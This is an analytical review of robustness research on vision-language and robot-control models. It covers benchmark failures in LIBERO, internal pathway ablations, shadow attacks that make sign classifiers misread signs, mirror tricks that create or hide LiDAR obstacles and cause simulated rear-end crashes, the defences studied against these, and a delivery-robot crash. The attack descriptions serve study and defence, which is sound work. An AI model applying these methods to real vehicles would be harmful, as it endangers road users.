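Suppose JPEG compression flips 10 of 100 answers by Qwen3-VL-8B. FlipDir would restore about seven of them but change about 12 of the other 90. It would restore as many answers as it disturbed if 16% had flipped, but the actual flip rate on the science questions was probably lower. In half of the searches for examples, Qwen3-VL-8B did not give both a flipped and an unflipped answer, usually because 15 altered images in a row left its answer unchanged. Successful searches took nearly nine altered images on average. In routine use, FlipDir might therefore disturb more answers than it restores, even though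 it balanced the two better than three earlier methods in all 18 combinations.

FlipDir also needs calibration for each model, dataset and known type of alteration, which means collecting flipped examples, extracting the directions, and choosing the strength and the layer of the network to modify. To test how well the directions transfer, Jung and colleagues extracted them from one dataset and alteration and applied them to another. The combined score, an average of the three percentages that drops sharply if any of them is low, fell by 0.1 to 6.8 points. But they still chose the layer and strength for the new setting, so the test doesn't show how FlipDir would handle an alteration nobody had anticipated. They acknowledge that they haven't found one set of directions that works for all alterations. The method also requires access to the network's internal states, which users of proprietary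 models don't have.

### Do spatial questions flip more often?

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared nine categories of question on SeedBench. Sideways shifts affected 23% of the images for questions about spatial relations, compared with an average of 21% across all categories. Padding and cropping affected 26% of the images for spatial questions, compared with an average of 22%. Spatial questions therefore flipped slightly more often than average, but the difference may partly reflect cases in which moving or cropping the image changed the correct answer. Questions that required counting or reading text were more fragile, with shifts affecting 31% of the images in both categories. Wani and colleagues leave a similar breakdown to future work.

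None of these comparisons separates images with glass, mirrors, confusing shadows or conflicting depth cues from the rest, so any link between flips and the structure of a scene is an inference from the margin explanation. If a model scores the depth of a glass door and the depth of the table behind it almost equally, the gap between the two answers is small and a slight shift could change the answer. A strong but misleading cue, such as an object's height in the image, should produce a large gap and the same wrong answer every time. Researchers could test both predictions by applying Rosenfeld and colleagues' alterations to the photographs of glass in MD-3k and to the counter examples in SpatialTunnel.

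## Robot tests in which a misreading becomes a wrong action

Much of the evidence on how misreadings lead vision-language-action models (VLAs) to make wrong movements comes from LIBERO, a 2023 benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO runs in simulation, so a robot can attempt each task hundreds of times, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong with physical cameras and grippers.

### Why near-perfect LIBERO scores meant little

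LIBERO has four main suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the robot puts a named grocery item, such as the alphabet soup, in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it has to pick out one black bowl by its position, such as the bowl next to the cookie box, and put it on a plate. Tasks in the Goal suite range from opening a drawer to putting a wine bottle on a rack, and each task in the Long suite has two subtasks. A VLA trains on recorded demonstrations of these tasks, then usually attempts each one 50 times.

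By 2025, many VLAs succeeded in more than 90% of attempts, and π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, averaged 97%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that the models are tested on the tasks they were trained on. The instruction, objects, room and goal are the same, and the starting positions differ by amounts a person can barely see. A robot could therefore score well by replaying a memorised movement without looking.

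LIBERO-PRO changes one thing at a time. The table shows success rates on the Object suite for π0.5, its predecessor π0 and OpenVLA, an openly available VLA. All three scored about 98% on the unchanged tasks.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of the objects | 98 | 94 | 98 |
| Wording of the instruction | 98 | 90 | 96 |
| Background | 0 | 29 | 73 |
| Position of the objects | 0 | 0 | 17 |
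| Task requested | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The high scores in the first two rows don't show that the robots recognised the objects or understood the new wording. In one test, the robot had learned to put salad dressing in the basket. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they changed the instruction to "xxx", it still fetched the salad dressing, and when they removed the target, the arm made almost the same movement towards the empty spot. They present these runs as illustrations and don't count how often each behaviour occurred.

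With moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts in the Goal suite, so Zhou and colleagues' summary of their results as a collapse to 0% is too strong for this model. Its success was almost all-or-nothing depending on the task. π0.5 put the cream cheese in the bowl in 98% of attempts and the bowl in the top drawer in 94%, but it never put the bowl on the plate or on the stove.

The zeros also don't prove that VLAs can't learn to find a moved object. In the demonstrations, each object stays near one place, so going to that place and going to the object are the same movement. The training therefore doesn't penalise a model for learning to go to the place instead of the object.

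### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger test with 10,030 task variants. The variants change the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the wording, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The table shows success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with a different training method and a second camera on the robot's wrist.

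| Model | Camera | Layout | Arm pose | Noise | Wording | Light | Background | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 28.5 | 3.5 | 15.2 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| π0 | 13.8 | 68.9 | 6.0 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 65.1 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 74.4 | 61.0 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 61.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 74.2 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 69.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 10.4 | 69.9 | 38.7 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 55.8 |
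| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 55.6 | 68.7 | 21.7 | 78.6 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 67.9 |
| The same, trained on changed scenes | 92.8 | 77.6 | 30.3 | 89.3 | 85.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 79.5 |

The projection formula shows why a new camera position is so disruptive. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning the camera by 5 degrees moves an object near the centre of the image by about 87 pixels. A model that acted as if the camera had not turned would misplace an object 1 m away by about 9 cm, enough to miss a soup can. Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. They turned the camera by up to 10 degrees, moved it to as much as twice its original distance, or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees.

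Only the model in the last row trained on changed scenes. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under varied conditions to train it, and the model's score on camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Since the same procedure generated the training and test scenes, this shows that a model can learn to cope with these kinds of change. The score on layout changes rose much less, from 68.7% to 77.6%, and a new arm pose still caused most attempts to fail. Coping with a new arm pose is at least partly a problem of motor control rather than vision.

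Two changes together did more damage than their separate effects predict. Let s be the success rate with no change, s₁ and s₂ the rates with one change each, and s₁₂ the rate with both. If each change removed the same share of successes regardless of the other, then

s₁₂ = s₁s₂ / s

If a robot succeeds in 95% of trials with no changes, 60% with one change and 75% with another, and the two changes act independently, its predicted success rate with both is 0.60 × 0.75 / 0.95 = 47%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each pair, and success was consistently below the prediction. Scores for single changes therefore overestimate how well a robot would do in a new kitchen, where the camera, lighting and layout would all differ at once.

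The layout category combines two changes, adding objects to the table and moving the target. The extra objects barely affected several models, including π0, but moving the target lowered success sharply. Clutter seems to be less of a problem for these models than a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

OpenVLA-OFT scored well on reworded instructions largely because it ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success in the Object suite hardly changed. Its success fell almost to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and the robot usually went for the original target.

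### Going to the old scene's target or the object's old place

A robot that goes to the wrong place may be repeating the movement it associates with the scene or the one it associates with the instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues distinguished these errors in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) by recording where the gripper first closes.

Suppose the soup always stood at place A in demonstrations of the soup task, and the butter always stood at place B in demonstrations of the butter task. The soup scene also contains butter, but at place C. The soup scene is now loaded and the robot is asked for the butter. If it goes to A, it is following a scene shortcut, because it performs the task it learned in this scene. If it goes to B, it is following an instruction shortcut, because it responds to the word "butter" by going where the butter used to be, although something else or nothing may be there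 now. Only if it goes to C has it found the butter in the image.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with five pairs of scene and request. In a second test, they kept the instruction the same and swapped the requested object with another. The table shows where the gripper first closed, as a percentage of attempts. A few attempts ended elsewhere.

| Model | New request: scene's old target | New request: object's training place | New request: correct object | Swapped: training place | Swapped: correct object |
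|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 | 60.5 | 21 |

In the swap test, five of the models look the same because both shortcuts lead to the same place. The new request distinguishes them. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly ignore the instruction, as Fei and colleagues also found for OpenVLA-OFT. The π models respond to it, but they use the object's name to recall a place instead of searching the image for the object.

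π0.5 is the exception in the swap test, where it found the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. To see whether it could locate objects by name, Zhang and colleagues measured its attention, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input contributes to the processing of another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the words "wine bottle" to the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, π0.5's attention to the named object was 6.4 times the average for the image. For π0, it was 0.8 times.

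π0 and π0.5 both start from PaliGemma, a VLM whose attention also follows moved objects. π0 had already lost this ability after its general robot training, before it saw any LIBERO demonstrations, whereas π0.5 had kept it. Yet π0.5 still went to the old place three times in five.

### Cutting the two routes from words to movement

In π0.5, the instruction can affect the arm by two routes. On the grounding pathway, the network first adds information from the instruction to its internal codes for image patches, so the codes for patches showing butter can also indicate that butter was requested. The part of the network that produces movements then uses those codes. On the direct pathway, this part uses the words of the instruction without going through the image.

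Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway in turn by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, while keeping the image and the instruction the same. They ran 200 attempts of the swap test for each condition and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object. In two of the five tasks, that object now stood at a place the model had encountered in other tasks, so they left out successes in those two tasks in case they came from a shortcut.

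| Condition | First closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Unmodified π0.5 | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 of 200 |
| Both blocked | 4 of 200 |

The drop to zero after the grounding pathway was blocked suggests that this pathway already guides some of π0.5's movements. If the model had located the object but did not use the information, blocking the pathway would have changed nothing. The drop could also reflect general damage, since Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which disrupting the exchange between image and text badly hurt performance even on unchanged tasks.

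Random damage is a less likely explanation for the direct pathway result, because it rarely makes a robot more accurate. Blocking this pathway more than doubled the number of correct grasps and raised completed tasks from 15 to 81. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 attempts with the pathway blocked. The direct pathway therefore adds almost nothing when objects are in their usual places and causes errors when they are not. Blocking it made no difference in π0, as expected if that model has no information about the object's new position to use instead.

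These errors resemble those in the depth experiments, where Qwen3-VL-8B encoded which object was nearer but often based its answers on height or size. Even without the direct pathway, π0.5 still missed the moved object in most attempts.

### Strengthening one pathway and removing the other

The correction that Zhang and colleagues propose, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), uses both cuts while the robot is running. π0.5 starts from a random movement and improves it in small steps. At each step it predicts a velocity v, the direction and amount by which to change the planned movement. PSG also computes the velocity with each pathway blocked. The difference in each case is that pathway's contribution:

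v_g = v − v(grounding blocked)  and  v_d = v − v(direct blocked)

The corrected velocity is

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

with a = 5 and b = 1. This removes the direct pathway's contribution and adds five times the grounding pathway's.

In a simplified one-dimensional case, positive velocities point towards the moved butter and negative ones towards its old place. Suppose the velocity v is −1, so the arm is heading for the old place. It is −1.4 with grounding blocked and −0.2 with the direct pathway blocked. Subtracting each of these from v gives v_g = 0.4 and v_d = −0.8. The corrected velocity is −1 + 5 × 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.8, so the arm now heads for the butter.

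An older method, CAG, compares the prediction with and without the whole instruction and strengthens the difference, which strengthens both contributions together. For the alphabet soup, CAG lowered correct first grasps from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the other first grasps were of the butter, which stood where the soup had been.

For moved objects in the Object suite, PSG raised correct first grasps from 22.0% to 52.6% and completed tasks from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success fell slightly on the original tasks, from 96.7% to 95.2%, and on LIBERO-Plus layout changes, from 85.8% to 82.5%. Zhang and colleagues chose the values of a and b partly on starting positions also used in the evaluation, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

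PSG can only strengthen information that the model already has. For the barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention showed little preference for the right object, and PSG didn't help. Distance was also a limit. In the Goal suite, unmodified π0.5 reached every target that had moved less than 20 cm but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. PSG raised the success rate for these farther targets to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the grounding contribution with a push in the true direction of the object, the rate rose to 81%.

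Distance may matter partly because the part of the network that controls movement attends most to objects near the gripper. If the arm has gone to the object's old position, the model can detect the object and adjust when it is 10 cm away, but at 40 cm the model refines a grasp in the wrong place.

### A missing object matters less than "left" and "right"

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions instead of the scene. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's VLA GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of the Long suite. In some instructions, they replaced the objects with ones that appear in no LIBERO scene. In others, they swapped directions ("the left plate" became "the right plate"), used synonyms or more general words, or deleted the whole text.

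Their main technique is activation patching. They run the model once with the correct instruction and once with the altered one, then repeat the altered run with one layer's internal state copied from the correct run. The effect of the layer is

effect = error with the layer restored − error with the altered instruction

where the error measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one. Suppose the error is 0.10 with the correct instruction and 0.30 with the altered one. If restoring layer 5 lowers it to 0.14, the effect is −0.16, so that layer accounts for most of the damage.

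Patching every layer this way is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects from gradients, which describe how the error responds to very small changes in the internal state. They then checked selected layers with the exact method. In GR00T, naming a non-existent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, while swapping directions had some of the largest effects, even though it hardly changed the overall pattern of the network's internal states. As with the flips in VLM answers, a small change to the internal states can have more effect than a large one if it is in the right direction.

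The evidence for π0.5 is weaker. Its internal states also changed little when the instruction named a missing object, but the estimated effects barely correlated with the exact ones (0.09, compared with 0.95 for GR00T) and had the opposite sign for swapped directions. The exact method did confirm that directions have a strong effect in several layers.

This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that an object's name sends π0.5 to a particular place. One explanation is that the model associates only names from its training data with places. When asked for an object it has never seen on the table, it may then rely on the scene instead. The choice of moments also matters because they came from all stages of the demonstrations. When the gripper is already holding a mug above a plate, the image alone largely determines the next movement.

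Wulff and Cangelosi moved no robot in this study and compared every prediction with the original demonstration, even when the new instruction called for a different movement. A strong response to "right" in place of "left" shows that the word affects the predicted movement, but not that the robot would have gone to the right-hand plate. A weak response to a missing object is more worrying in practice, because the safe reaction would be to stop. VLMs showed a similar weakness in the grounding benchmarks, where several drew a box for nearly every phrase that matched nothing in the image.

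### The wrong bowl, and the right bowl in the wrong place

A failed task doesn't show whether the robot chose the wrong object or handled the right one badly. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from the Spatial suite. In the first, a selection error, the robot is told to take the bowl that is not between the plate and the ramekin, but it grasps the one that is. That bowl is a distractor that matches the instruction except for the word "not". In the second, the robot takes the correct bowl from the cabinet but puts it in the ramekin instead of on the plate.

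Li and colleagues classify the second case as an execution error, along with empty grasps and dropped objects. That is debatable, because the arm may have worked perfectly while the model misidentified the destination, which would make it a grounding error about the plate.

Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how common each kind is. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the gripper first closed on the requested object, and then the percentage of tasks completed. The objects had moved in every attempt. For Goal tasks without a grasp, the first contact counts instead. RSS is a method that requires extra training.

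| Model | Object: right target / completed | Goal: right target / completed | Spatial: right target / completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2 / 0.6 | 29.6 / 0.0 | 85.4 / 27.6 |
| SmolVLA | 0.0 / 0.0 | 24.8 / 0.0 | 88.8 / 0.0 |
| π0 | 0.0 / 0.2 | 22.8 / 14.0 | 90.0 / 8.4 |
| π0.5 | 22.0 / 16.6 | 75.8 / 33.2 | 90.0 / 45.2 |
| π0.5 with PSG | 52.6 / 40.8 | 87.0 / 40.8 | 90.0 / 52.4 |
| RSS | 78.8 / 54.8 | 66.8 / 30.2 | 90.4 / 53.2 |

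In the Object suite, at least 74% of π0.5's failures began with the gripper closing somewhere other than on the requested object, but in the Spatial suite at least 82% came after it had closed on the correct bowl. The share of failures due to selection depends so heavily on the tasks that a figure from one suite is a poor guide to another. Several models score exactly 90.0% in the Spatial suite, which suggests that they reached the bowl in nine of the ten tasks and never in the tenth. Those nine tasks may mainly test whether a robot can carry the bowl to the right destination.

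FIT-MAC adds a layer of checks to an unchanged VLA. One component extracts the target, the destination and their relations from the instruction. An object detector finds candidates in the image, and a VLM chooses between them when the detector's confidence is low. While the arm moves, another component checks whether the chosen object still fits the description and whether the gripper is getting closer to it. If the object doesn't fit, FIT-MAC searches again. If the arm stalls, a simple controller takes over and steers the gripper to the chosen object or destination.

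OpenVLA alone scored zero on these tests. Combined with FIT-MAC, it completed 93.4% of Object tasks with moved objects and 87.2% of those with a new request, by far the highest Object scores that Li and colleagues list. It did worse in the Spatial suite, at 40.2% and 37.8% respectively, and on Object tasks with changed backgrounds, at 48.8%. Comparisons with other methods are uncertain because the papers report different baseline scores. For unmodified π0.5 with moved objects in the Spatial suite, Li and colleagues list 20%, while Zhang and colleagues measured 45.2%.

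In FIT-MAC's component tests, removing the correction of targets lowered OpenVLA's average success over both suites and all changes from 78.7% to 73.5%, and removing the correction of execution lowered it to 54.7%. The larger drop does not necessarily mean that execution is the bigger problem, because the controller for execution errors also repairs errors of selection. It steers the gripper to the object that the detector has found, so when OpenVLA heads for the old place and stalls there, the controller takes the arm to the new one. FIT-MAC also intervened in 99.8% of attempts in the Object suite in which only the objects' appearance had changed, although OpenVLA alone completes 98% of those. Much of the gain in that suite probably comes from a conventional detector and controller performing the task in place of the VLA.

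The results for π0.5 in the Spatial suite point to a simpler remedy, which is rewriting the instruction. Li and colleagues report a success rate on new requests of 1% for the unmodified model and 25% for the full system. With the execution controller switched off, the rate was 47%, and FIT-MAC recorded no interventions. The main remaining change was an instruction rewritten around the object the detector had chosen. The model could evidently carry out many of these tasks once the instruction was rewritten, and the controller caused some attempts to fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

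## Physical attacks that use shadows and mirrors

In the perturbation and robot tests, researchers chose a set of changes in advance and counted how many caused an error. An attacker searches for a change that will cause one. Even if that change is ordinary, such as a shadow on a road sign, the attack's success rate measures how often the search succeeds, not how often such changes cause errors.

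### A search for the worst case

Suppose 2% of the shadows that might fall on a sign would make a network misread it. A car that passes when a random shadow is on the sign then has a 2% chance of misreading it. An attacker who tries 100 shadows, chosen independently at random, has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. A search that uses the results of earlier tries usually needs fewer.

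More generally, let e(x, s) be 1 if the network misreads sign x under shadow s, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

ordinary failure rate = average of e(x, s) over signs and the shadows that occur on them

attack success rate = average over signs of the largest e(x, s) the search can find

An attack can therefore succeed on nearly every sign even if the network rarely fails in ordinary use. The share of affected images in the perturbation tests falls between the attack's success rate and the ordinary failure rate, because those tests used a set of alterations chosen in advance.

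### Shadows on traffic signs

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked two small networks that classify images of traffic signs. One recognised the 16 most common types in LISA, a dataset of US signs, and the other recognised the 43 types in GTSRB, a dataset of German signs. Both classified at least 99% of unaltered images correctly.

The team darkened a triangular area of each sign to 43% of its original lightness, the average for real shadows in a collection of photographs. They then used only the network's outputs to search for a triangle that changed its answer. They found one for 98.23% of the LISA images and 90.47% of the GTSRB images. The networks evidently responded partly as if the sign itself had changed, though a person would recognise the triangle as a shadow.

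Successful searches took an average of 91 tries on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. Each search stopped at its first error, so the model must have still answered correctly under most of the shadows tried. The failure rate under a random shadow was probably far below 98%.

These images were edited, so Zhong and colleagues also cast a real shadow on a US 25 mph speed limit sign and filmed it with an approaching camera. The network misread the sign in all 220 frames and read it as 35 mph in 95.91% of them, so a majority vote over the frames would also have been wrong. But the test used one sign in one video, and successive frames show almost the same shadow, so it is closer to one trial than to 220. The team also outlined the sign by hand in each frame, and no vehicle acted on the network's answers. The attack needs a single strong light source, which limits where it works.

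### Defences that look at edges

Zhong and colleagues retrained both networks with random shadows added to the training images. The attack then failed on 40.93% of LISA images, up from 1.73%, and on 25.57% of GTSRB images, up from 9.53%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than 0.1 points.

*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) gives the network a fourth image channel alongside red, green and blue. One version of this channel is a map of edges. Another is a threshold map, in which a pixel is white if it is brighter than a weighted average of its neighbourhood and black otherwise. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 200 is white if its neighbourhood averages 150. A shadow that reduces both values to 43% of their original level makes them 86 and 64.5, so the pixel stays white. The map changes mainly along the shadow's border, where part of the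 neighbourhood is still in the light.

With the edge map, the attack failed on 78% of GTSRB images, and accuracy on unaltered images was about 98%. The threshold map did almost as well. The new channel may not explain the whole improvement, since the training images also included random shadows and rotated or sheared copies. Wang and colleagues call this level of protection insufficient for critical tasks.

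### Newer networks and complete driving systems

Larger classifiers remain vulnerable. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the standard network ResNet-18 recognised 96.01% of unaltered GTSRB signs but 61.38% under a shadow attack. Training guided by text descriptions of the signs raised accuracy under attack by 12.5 points. Irrelevant text lowered it by 6.41 points, so the content of the descriptions mattered. The 61.38% isn't directly comparable with the 2022 results, because an attack's success rate depends on how thoroughly it searches as well as on the network.

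Researchers have also extended the attacks beyond single images of signs. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) optimise one shadow over a whole sequence of images of a sign, as seen from an approaching car. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) uses bright strips of sunlight on shaded road that resemble lane markings. The strips caused false lane detections in simulation, on a miniature road and in a private field test, and filtering the images beforehand gave only limited protection. Because lane-keeping software steers by the detected lines, these errors could lead to a wrong movement more directly than a misread sign.

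There is less evidence about how shadows affect the VLMs now used in driving research. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) includes tests of whether a model can identify shadowed signs. Tests of driving decisions have used printed patterns instead. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues put such patterns on an obstacle vehicle. The VLM-controlled test vehicle crashed into it, and route completion fell by 61.11%. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) also uses printed patches, in a driving simulator. These results may overstate what a shadow could do to the same models, because a printed patch can have any pattern and colour, whereas a shadow can only darken what is already there.

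### How a mirror misplaces a real object

LiDAR doesn't depend on sunlight, because it sends out its own laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse comes back after time t, the sensor calculates the distance as

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light. It then places a point at that distance in the direction in which the pulse left. This assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line.

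A pulse that reaches an object via a mirror breaks this assumption. As with the lamp in the wall mirror, the sensor measures the length of the path correctly but places the point behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Many such points form a phantom, a copy of a real object in the wrong place. The copied object can be the approaching car itself. Defences that look for forged laser pulses don't help, since every pulse is the sensor's own.

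A mirror can also hide an object from lidar. Pulses that would have hit a traffic cone strike the mirror first and bounce elsewhere. If they reach the ground and return, the scan may show what looks like open road.

### A test car that braked for its own reflection

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with a LiDAR on the roof of a car. In the hiding test, the car stood still with a mirror between it and a cone ahead. The cone vanished from the scan at every mirror angle, and Autoware, an open-source driving system, marked the cone's position as free. The team didn't test whether the car would then drive into the cone.

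In the phantom test, the car approached a mirror at the roadside. Autoware detected an unknown object with a small mirror and a car, at 74% confidence, with the largest one. The team then let Autoware drive at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. It stopped for the phantom in every attack that the team counts as successful, but this isn't a success rate because it excludes any run in which no usable phantom appeared.

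An unnecessary stop at 8 km/h is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the researchers tested higher speeds in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened in all three mirror arrangements they list. The simulation is weaker evidence than the road test because it added clusters of points calculated from formulas fitted to the road measurements, instead of tracing laser beams via a mirror. A standard CARLA driving program also controlled the car instead of Autoware, and the collision depended on how closely the second car followed and how quickly it reacted.

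### Three physical cues in MirrorGuard

Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorGuard*, describe software that removes phantom points before the driving system uses the scan. It first looks for large, flat, upright surfaces that might be mirrors, then checks three cues:

- The line from the sensor to a phantom point has to pass through the mirror's outline.
- A mirror is opaque, so a point that appears behind it on such a line can't have come from a direct return.
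- The pulse reflects off the mirror twice, on the way out and on the way back, which makes the phantom dimmer.

The light reflects off the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects a share ρ each time, the returning signal is ρ² times as strong as it would be without that loss. For ρ = 0.9, this is 0.81. But the measured phantoms were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. Two reflections alone can't explain the difference unless the mirror is poor. The reflected car probably accounts for some of it, since Bouferroum and colleagues note that even a car that looks bright to people can be dark to a LiDAR. The third cue may therefore be less reliable for other reflected objects.

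The team tested MirrorGuard on nine recordings from the 2025 mirror study. It removed 96.31% of the labelled points on the phantom car, and 98.30% of the points it removed were reflections. It wrongly removed 48 of the 33,906 other points in the region behind the detected boards, where mistakes are most likely.

This is good evidence that the cues work on a real sensor, but it doesn't show that they work everywhere. All nine recordings come from one site and one sensor, and the two studies share several authors. Some of MirrorGuard's fixed limits were also based on the original attack. Even with its two extra alarms switched off, including the one that uses those limits, MirrorGuard removed 94.1% of the phantom points.

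Learned detectors were less dependable in new conditions. Five detectors trained on simulated attacks found at least 96.6% of the phantom points in new simulated drives, but on the real recordings they removed far more genuine points than phantom ones. LMNet, one of the five, matched MirrorGuard when it was trained on the real recordings, but it found only 50.0% of the phantom points when the mirror was at an angle outside its training range.

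### Driving with and without the filter

Bouferroum and colleagues also ran Autoware in CARLA, this time tracing the reflected beams. The table combines the results for two mirror angles. The collision tests were separate drives at one of those angles, with a second car following.

| Condition | Drives in which the car stopped | Collisions from behind |
|---|---|---|
| No mirror, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |
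| Board present, reflection switched off | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| Mirror, no defence | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 |
| Mirror, MirrorGuard on | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 |

The second row shows that the reflection, not the roadside board, caused the stops. The ten drives at each angle differed only in when the software started, so they are repeats of one situation, not a sample of different roads. Without MirrorGuard, the car typically stood still for less than a second at the angle used in the collision tests. That was long enough for the following car to hit it, given that car's 1.75-second reaction time.

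Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path, so a phantom can cause a stop even when it isn't classified as a car. On the real recordings, Autoware's main detector classified the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans. With the largest mirror, an unfiltered phantom overlapped the path in 41 of 85 scans, which MirrorGuard reduced to one.

Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows how the filter works. When they made the phantom about twice as bright, MirrorGuard removed 89.30% of its points on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation. The simulated car still didn't stop for it in any of ten drives.

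MirrorGuard delays about 5% of the points in each scan while it checks the cues over several scans. These points reach Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. At 20 km/h, the car travels 4.1 m in 0.73 seconds, so it could be late to detect a pedestrian who steps in front of a suspected mirror.

The filter also can't restore a hidden object, because it only removes points. Its performance in ordinary traffic is largely untested. It made no false removals in the simulated drives without an attack, or on the driven path in two recordings of city driving. But those recordings contain only 459 scans, less than a minute at ten scans per second. Bouferroum and colleagues haven't tested it specifically on glass facades and wet roads, which produce reflections without any attacker.

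### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor can expose a phantom only if the mirror doesn't mislead it in the same way. Yahia and colleagues tried a thermal camera, and at the phantom's position it showed only the temperature of the surroundings. Thermal cameras are less useful when everything is equally warm or when rain or dirt covers the lens.

They also suggest checking LiDAR against an ordinary camera, assuming the camera will show no car where the LiDAR reports one. That assumption is doubtful if the camera looks into the same mirror, because it would show the reflected car at a size that fits the LiDAR's distance. In the mirror photographs described earlier, adding a depth map that contained the same error made one VLM worse at judging collisions.

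A second LiDAR has a similar weakness. The image in a flat mirror stays in the same place wherever it is viewed from, so two scanners that both receive the reflection would detect the phantom at the same position. The second scanner helps only if it is mounted where the reflection doesn't reach it.

A second camera would capture the same shadow on a sign, just as successive frames did in the 2022 test. A stored map of speed limits would be a better check, because the light on the sign doesn't affect it.

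Even with independent sensors, the system has to decide which one to trust when they disagree. At night, a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects, and a rule that discards every object detected by only one sensor would discard that obstacle. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the car could slow down until the sensors agree. This is safer than ignoring either sensor, but an attacker with a mirror could still hold up traffic.

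## Reports from deployed vehicles and delivery robots

In an ordinary accident, nobody has arranged the scene as an attacker would. Witnesses can see where a robot went, but usually only its operator has the camera images and software records that could explain why.

### Crossing on red in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Bolt delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn and collided with a city bus. Starship Technologies, an Estonian company with several thousand robots around the world, developed the robot. ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, the first English report from Estonia's public broadcaster, relies mostly on the city's transport company, TLT. According to TLT, the robot entered the crossing on a red light, the bus driver braked sharply and several standing passengers fell. Video from the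 bus shows the collision and the bus pushing the robot along the road.

There is good evidence that the light was red. Starship has since tried to explain why the robot misread the signal, and a company has little reason to explain an error that its robot didn't make. The confirmation from the driver and other road users in that report is weaker evidence, because in the Estonian version, ERR's *Pakirobot põhjustas vigastatutega liiklusõnnetuse*, TLT's spokesperson stressed only that they had noticed the robot approaching.

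The number of injuries is less certain. TLT put it at "up to nine". In ERR News' follow-up, *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*, TLT board member Andrei Novikov said that nobody asked for an ambulance when the driver checked on the passengers. One passenger later complained to TLT about their health. Other outlets stated the figure more firmly. Kaper (2026), in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, reports nine injured passengers, and Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports "at least nine", although he relies on ERR's report.

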